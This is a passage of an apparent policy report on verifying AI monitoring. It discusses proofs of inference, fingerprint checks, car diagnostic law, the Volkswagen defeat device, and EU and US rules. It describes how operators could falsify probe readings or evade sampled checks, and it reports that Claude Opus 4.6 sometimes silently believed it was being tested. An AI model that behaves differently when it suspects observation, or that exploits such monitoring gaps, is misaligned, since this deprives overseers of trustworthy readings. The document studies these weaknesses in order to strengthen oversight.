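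FlashProve's speed depends on proving many requests together. On one H100, a common data-centre GPU, it reached 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, but only 17 with one request at a time (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A batch takes nearly four minutes. FlashProve uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The one previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

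The four-minute wait makes these proofs too slow to be part of an alarm. The loop probe on Apertus typically fired 172 tokens before the loop began, so an operator would have to act on the unproved reading and supply the proof afterwards.

Proving only a random sample of requests would make the extra GPU time manageable. If an operator proved one request in 1,000, the extra time would be 7–9% instead of 7,200–9,400%. An outsider would have to choose the sample, and only after the operator had submitted a hash of all its readings. Otherwise the operator could falsify only the readings it knew nobody would check. If it falsified 1% of all its readings, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false reading.

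### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default a proof checks only one token, confirming that the stated token is the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, and if the operator cuts a reply short, it still passes as a shorter reply.

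Solberg developed a competing system and so has an interest in these criticisms, but they concern stated features of the design. Sable covers whole replies, including random sampling, though it has other drawbacks:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
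| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against standard serving software and Solberg measured Sable against its own.

FlashProve and Sable both prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one that companies normally serve. A proof needs one exact answer, but rounding makes the results of ordinary inference vary slightly between machines, so both systems use a version of the model that contains only whole numbers. The most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from that of the usual 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Sable's differed at 13.7%. An operator could serve the whole-number version to its customers so that the proof matched the served model exactly, but it would have to accept any loss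 of quality.

This difference also limits what a proof could reveal about faulty serving software. When a bug makes the served model choose the wrong token, the operator can't prove that token, and this failure is a useful sign of trouble. But if healthy software also fails the check at 7–9% of positions, an auditor would need to see many failures to notice a fault that affected one token in 1,000.

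The guarantee also depends on the software being correct. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking proofs, to confirm the protocol's main security properties. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Fingerprints and spot checks

Auditors who have the model can avoid most of this overhead by running it themselves. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the operator records a hash of selected features of the activations while the model writes, and the auditor later recomputes those features from the finished text. Checking is quicker than writing because a model can process a finished text in one pass instead of a token at a time. If the auditor generated a new reply instead, a tiny rounding difference could change one token and then every token after it.

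The comparison has to tolerate rounding differences, which a dishonest operator can exploit. Suppose the auditor's copy gives an activation of 12.29, an honest operator's machine gives 12.31, and a version of the model that uses less compute gives 12.20. Requiring an exact match would reject the honest operator, while a tolerance of 0.15 would accept both. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept only the honest operator. Checking many activations makes it easier to tell the two apart, but some shortcuts change the values too little to detect. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) examines one that skips parts of a long prompt that get almost no attention from the model. With 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of text, an operator could have skipped 34–55% of a small Qwen model's computation without changing the outputs by more than normal rounding does. Requiring the operator to record one more intermediate value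 cut this to 19–37%.

Fingerprints are poorly suited to closed models. Song notes that the checker needs the weights, the full text including any hidden instructions, and the random seed used for sampling. A company might give these to a regulator's inspector under strict controls, but it won't give them to its customers.

*FlashProve-Next* tries to combine fingerprints with secrecy. The operator runs the model normally and records intermediate values, then commits to the record and proves only a random sample of the steps. Each proof starts from the recorded inputs for that step, so rounding errors don't build up across steps and the allowed difference can stay small. In tests on five models, the method didn't wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations.

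The sample size shows what sampling gives up. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance of catching it with k samples is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5, ten samples give a 99.9% chance of detecting the errors. Song uses far more because an operator can keep trying until the random choices miss its errors. Taking 105 samples from each of three kinds of step keeps the total chance of success below one in a trillion, even over 2⁶⁴ attempts. An operator could still get just under half the work wrong and pass. Lowering this threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and require about 6.6 times the resources for the proof.

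That threshold is reasonable for catching an operator that secretly switches to a cheaper model, because nearly every step would then be wrong. It would not protect a single probe score, because an operator could run the model correctly and falsify only the probe step. The proof would therefore have to check the probe every time instead of relying on random sampling to include it.

### Could a proof include a probe score?

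A proof of inference should be able to include a probe's score, though this conclusion is based on how the proofs work, not on a reported result. A linear probe adds very little arithmetic. On a layer with 5,000 activations, it needs 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas Maverick uses about 17 billion of its parameters per token. The proof already has to cover nearly all the activations that the probe would read.

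The operator would need to commit to the probe and its threshold as well as to the model. Otherwise, the operator could choose a probe that never fires and give a valid proof that it hadn't fired. A proof could then show that the score was below the threshold without revealing the score or the probe. Keeping these secret would be useful because attackers who know exactly what a monitor detects can try to avoid triggering it.

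The whole-number version of the model used for the proof has slightly different activations from the served model, so a score near the threshold might set off the alarm in one and not the other. The developer would have to measure the probe's false-alarm rate and lead time again on the whole-number version.

Some telemetry would still be impractical or impossible to prove with FlashProve. De Negri and colleagues let answers run to 4,096 tokens, four times FlashProve's limit, and the collapse alarms for reinforcement learning compare readings across many training steps. Semantic entropy needs several answers to each question, so proving a score based on ten answers would take about ten times as much computation as proving a single answer. FlashProve proves only inference, so an operator vouching for gradient norms would have to use attestation or a log. Attestation is also more practical for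 most probes, if the regulator trusts the chip maker.

### How ready these tools are

Companies already use many of the necessary parts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while people use them. It rated each on a four-point scale, from already deployable to purely speculative, using evidence from four companies. Fifteen of the 20 had a technical basis in commercial use in September 2026.

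The top rating requires only that the underlying technology is in commercial use, so this is further from a working system than the rating suggests. Many large models, for example, are mixtures of experts, which choose a few of their internal components to process each token. The serving software has to compute those choices, so an operator could log them with little extra work. A regulator would still need a way to receive the log, confirm that it is complete and interpret it.

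The ratings also involve some judgement. A second reviewer independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

More importantly, Ansari found that the ratings hold if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill and resources, but that none of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable operator backed by a state. Such an operator might force a chip maker to sign false records, or run an unreported model on other machines. A cryptographic proof would defeat the false signature, but it would not cover machines that the inspector doesn't know exist.

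These limits matter less for accidental collapse than for deliberate evasion. An operator that wants to know whether its own model is failing has no reason to forge the readings, so a simple log may be enough. The stronger tools are worth using when a bad reading would cost the operator money or force it to shut a system down.

### Secrecy and the test of validity

To find out whether a probe works, a regulator has to test it on sessions in which the model failed and sessions in which it didn't. Operators have good reasons to withhold what that test requires. The weights are valuable, the probe is easier to evade once people know how it works, and the sessions contain private conversations. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring a training run does.

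Small disclosures can add up. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but the protection weakens with use, so one commitment covers only about 16 million requests. Song describes a subtler leak. If rounding sometimes prevents an operator from producing a proof, those failures depend on hidden activations, and someone who collects enough of them can learn about the activations.

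Hourly totals protect users much better than transcripts, but a regulator can't tell from a total whether the probe missed any failures. The procedure in *Attestable Audits* suggests a way to check. The operator could load its model and probe into an enclave, and the regulator could load a mix of ordinary prompts and prompts known to cause loops. The enclave would release only the share of loops that the probe caught, the lead time and the false-alarm rate, with a signature tying these figures to the probe that the operator uses on live traffic. The figures would show how well the probe works on the regulator's prompts, so those prompts would need to resemble real use. Someone would also have to repeat the test whenever the operator changed the model.

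## Self-monitoring required by law in cars and in AI systems

By law, cars must detect some of their own failures. An on-board diagnostic system monitors the parts that control a car's exhaust, turns on a "Check Engine" light when one fails, and stores a code that helps a mechanic find the fault. California first required these systems on 1991 models. These early systems monitored only a few parts, and carmakers didn't have to link the alarms to a particular amount of pollution. A second generation, OBD II, added that link, and California has required it on all new petrol cars since 1996.

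### A number for malfunction

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) writes the state's rules. Its *Proposed Regulation Order*, which contains the OBD II rule with amendments proposed in 2015, defines many malfunctions by the pollution they cause. For one class of car, the standard is 160 milligrams of organic gases and nitrogen oxides per mile, and most monitors must detect a fault before emissions exceed 1.5 times that, or 240 milligrams. For a much cleaner class, the standard is 30 milligrams and the limit is 2.5 times that, or 75 milligrams. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies California's 2022 rule nationally from model year 2027, with some exceptions. In one EPA example, the limit is 3.33 times a standard of 15 milligrams.

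A petrol car usually has no instrument that measures these pollutants. Its monitors measure conditions inside the engine, and the maker runs tests to find which readings correspond to too much pollution. For misfires, where the fuel in a cylinder fails to burn, the maker finds the percentage over 1,000 engine turns that would push emissions past the limit. A four-cylinder engine fires about 2,000 times in that period, so a threshold of 2% means 40 misfires.

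The rule also limits false alarms. When a monitor first detects a fault, the system stores a provisional code. The light normally comes on only if the monitor detects the fault again the next time it runs on a later trip. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, both checks in a pair would be wrong once in 10,000 pairs. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the same bad fuel or cold weather could cause both errors. An earlier version also had CARB raise the emission threshold for some cars if even the most reliable monitoring method would otherwise give too many false detections.

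Emissions can exceed the standard before the light comes on, so the system detects that failure rather than predicting it. It does warn of a larger failure, in which emissions exceed the malfunction limit. Many of these faults, such as a worn catalyst, are collapses in the sense used here because they last until a mechanic repairs or replaces the part.

### How makers prove that the monitors work

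A monitor that rarely runs is of little use, so California sets a minimum for many monitors:

monitoring ratio = trips on which the monitor could have detected a fault / qualifying trips

A typical qualifying trip lasts at least ten minutes, with five minutes at 25 miles per hour or more and 30 seconds of continuous idling. For the catalyst, the oxygen sensors and many other parts, the minimum ratio is 0.336, or about one trip in three. A monitor that ran this often and never missed a fault would need about six qualifying trips, on average, to detect a fault twice and turn on the light. According to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel emissions, California raised the minimum for most heavy-vehicle monitors from 0.100 to 0.300. CARB's staff had been concerned that the monitors weren't running often enough in everyday use.

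Makers also have to show that the warning light responds to known faults. CARB chooses which groups of similar models a maker must test, up to three groups for a maker with a large range. The maker takes a high-mileage or artificially aged car and sets a part at the point where it should count as faulty, for example by fitting a worn catalyst or slowing a sensor's response. It then runs the car through an official emissions test, and the diagnostic system fails if the light stays off.

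The tests continue once production starts. Within six months, the maker must induce faults in production cars and report whether the system detected them. Within a year, it must report the monitoring ratios from a representative sample of at least 15 cars in each group, and it can't pick the cars with the best results. CARB can find a diagnostic system in breach of the rules even if the cars meet the emission standards on average.

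California can approve a car even if its diagnostic system has shortcomings. Under the 2015 text, the maker generally pays a fine of $25 or $50 per car for each shortcoming after the second, up to $500 per car. A maker that sold 100,000 cars with four $50 shortcomings would owe $10 million. If a required monitor is missing, the fine applies even if that is the first shortcoming.

### Protecting the fault codes

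A driver could try to pass an inspection by clearing the codes or disconnecting the battery beforehand. OBD II therefore keeps a permanent copy of any confirmed code that is keeping the warning light on. Only the diagnostic system can erase this copy, and only after the monitor has run again and found the fault gone.

The light needs checking too, because a broken light stays off, just as a working one does when the engine is healthy. Before the driver starts the engine, the light comes on for 15 to 20 seconds to show that it works. If the dashboard loses contact with the computer that controls the light, that counts as a fault, and the light must come on and stay on.

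California's rule also requires makers to protect the engine's settings against changes made without special tools, though EPA leaves that clause out of the federal version. For heavy vehicles, CARB's *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 2196.3* (2022) adds two inspection checks, comparing a vehicle's diagnostic data with data from similar vehicles and its software with approved versions. These checks can expose an owner who has altered the software, but they don't help if the maker designed the approved software to cheat.

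### Volkswagen's two sets of behaviour

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the government's explanation that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings identify a test fairly reliably because a car on laboratory rollers follows a published speed schedule and doesn't need to steer.

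Road measurements exposed the difference in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published tests of three diesel cars driven with portable instruments on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide standard and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the standard, although both had met it in CARB's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the standard. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but CARB later tested the cars and found only a limited improvement.

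Volkswagen eventually admitted using defeat device software in nearly half a million US cars, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The government's first notice, described in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered seven model years. EPA then told carmakers that it would look for such software in its own tests. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

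The laboratory readings were accurate, but the car was behaving differently from usual when they were taken, so cryptographic proof that they were genuine would not have helped. The on-board diagnostics weren't designed for this problem either, because they detect faulty parts, and software can turn down a part that works.

An AI system could create the same problem even if its developer didn't intend it. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and a probe's readings during such a test may differ from its readings in ordinary use. A regulator can send undisclosed test prompts through ordinary customer accounts, which is the closest equivalent to driving a car on the road, but it would see only the model's output. Unlike the university team, which could attach its own instruments to an exhaust pipe, an outsider needs the operator's help to attach a probe to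 a closed model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *AI Act* has the most developed monitoring duties for AI, and it applies most of them to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and some of the AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale, and oversee it in use.

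The Act leaves most of the contents of the log to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The appliedAI Institute advises providers to choose the data based on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose, so that the log can reveal departures from safe operation. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists the minimum records for these systems: when each session started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the results. These records describe how people used the system and include no measurements from inside the model.

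Both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. It also requires systems that continue to learn after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This is similar to the problem of models trained on their own text, but the Act sets no figure comparable to the 1.5 times an emission standard used for cars.

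The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

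These reports will cover failures that caused harm, but not alarms that prevented a failure or fired for no reason, so authorities couldn't use them to calculate a monitor's precision or false-alarm rate. A chatbot that loops until it runs out of tokens would rarely lead to a report, because the loop is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The chapter that contains the logging and robustness rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The incident rules are in a different chapter, but they depend on the same postponed definition of a high-risk system, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which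 made the change, gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

### Whether the standards reach inside the model

Two draft standards could make the logging duty more precise. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication in June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), which would leave providers of stand-alone systems less than six months before the logging duty applies.

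The European draft comes closest to internal telemetry. According to VDE, it distinguishes changes in a system's "internal factors", such as sensor values and performance, from other changes. "Internal" here seems to mean inside the whole system, so a camera reading or an error rate would qualify without anyone examining a network's activations. A provider could log a probe score as one of these factors if its risk assessment called for it, but nothing in the Act or in VDE's description of the draft appears to require this.

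Authorities can also ask the provider of a high-risk system for its logs and, if other checks prove insufficient, for its source code. Providers of large language models such as Claude and Gemini have separate duties because these are general-purpose models. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that this threshold doesn't count the computing done while people use the model. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, Article 92 allows it to request access through programming interfaces or other technical means. That access could include activations, but the inspection would be occasional, whereas telemetry has to run continuously.

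### The US position in December 2026

The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September.

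Three major proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

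These measures would give outsiders different opportunities to see internal readings:

| Measure | Status | Likely access to internal readings |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Logs on request, if the provider chose to record such readings |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Possible during an evaluation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the auditors' terms and the January standards |
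| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | Depends on how the regulator designs its evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Best placed, if evaluators have a right to see training logs and monitor scores |

An auditor of internal controls mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. The auditor might confirm that staff review every alarm but not find out how many failures the monitor misses. An evaluator who works inside the company could ask for the monitor's scores on particular sessions and compare them with what happened in those sessions. That would provide much better evidence, but only if the law gave the evaluator access to the scores and the sessions.

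### What carries over from cars

Numerical limits like those for cars can also work for some AI failures. A regulator could require that no more than one answer in 10,000 fall into an endless loop, and software could count the loops. The regulator could also limit how often a chip returns a wrong result, because repeating the calculation gives the correct result for comparison.

Demonstrations on known faults can also be used for AI systems. Researchers already create the equivalent of worn car parts, such as deliberately injected calculation errors and problems written to provoke loops. A regulator could require a developer to show, before release, that its alarm works on such faults.

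The car rule guards against unrealistic tests by requiring makers to wear down the catalyst in a way that represents real use. This is harder in AI because nobody knows how well injected faults represent real ones. Mahato and Ren's robot probe did well when something covered part of the image but much worse when the image shifted sideways. A developer could pass a demonstration that used partly covered images and still have an alarm that works poorly on shifted ones.

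The monitoring ratio may be the most useful idea to borrow. A required ratio of monitored sessions to all sessions might have revealed the transcripts that Anthropic left out of its first search for cybersecurity incidents. The total would have to include sessions from internal tests and training runs, not only those of paying customers.

AI mainly lacks a common unit for its failures, like milligrams of pollutant per mile for cars. A misfire, a slow sensor and a worn catalyst are different faults, but all matter because they cause pollution, so one limit can govern many monitors. An invented court case, a repetition loop and a drift into a user's delusions have no common unit. Internal readings don't supply one either, because the same reading can accompany success in one case and failure in another.

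Carmakers also know from experience most of the ways an engine's emissions controls fail, so the rule can list the parts and the faults. Many of these faults develop slowly enough that a check on one trip in three is adequate. An AI developer can list known failures such as loops and faulty chips, but may not discover others until after release. Some AI failures also happen too quickly for occasional checks. A loop probe, for example, has to run on every answer because its warning typically comes fewer than 200 tokens before the loop.

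AI systems also change much faster than cars. A carmaker can test one group of cars and sell the same design for a model year. At Anthropic, a routine change to load balancing made a small routing fault much worse within two days. A loop probe is specific to the model it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe and new error rates. If an AI rule copied the six months California allows for testing production cars, the developer might have replaced the model before the results arrived.

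### Whether to require telemetry now

The best argument for requiring self-monitoring now is that it would produce the missing evidence. Developers have the ordinary traffic that researchers need to measure false-alarm rates, but have little reason to publish unflattering results. If developers had to record every alarm, what staff did about it and whether a failure followed, a regulator could learn which signals predict failure. The regulator would also need a random sample of sessions without alarms to estimate how many failures the monitors missed.

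California's experience supports starting with an imperfect rule. The first diagnostic systems it required had no emission thresholds, and CARB has since revised OBD II several times to address manufacturers' difficulties and strengthen the monitoring. Delay also has drawbacks. AISI finds that new models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Companies can also add measurements more easily while they are designing their training and serving software than afterwards.

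However, a law could turn a poor measurement into a target. If it required developers to keep entropy above half its starting value during training, Zhang's healthy GPT-2 run would have broken the rule. A developer could comply by making the output more random, but in Srivastava's experiments this raised entropy and badly damaged the model. If the law relied on a probe instead, a developer could train the model until the probe stopped firing, and the fault might remain.

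A required alarm can also give false assurance, because customers may take the absence of a warning to mean that a system is safe when the monitor covers only the failures its designers thought of. Small developers would bear the costs along with large ones, and requirements may have to be postponed, as the EU's were, if the standards explaining how to meet them aren't ready. On the other hand, the EU set new dates only about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, so correcting a flawed law doesn't have to take years.

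The objection about poor measurements is strongest against a law that names an internal reading, such as entropy or a particular probe's score. California's rule mostly avoids this problem by limiting the pollution a fault may cause, letting the maker choose which engine readings to use, and requiring tests of whether the alarm works. An AI rule could do the same for loops or faulty chips, where people can agree on what failed. The case for a legal alarm threshold is much weaker for failures without an agreed limit, though a duty to keep records and report error rates could still help regulators find out whether such a threshold is possible.
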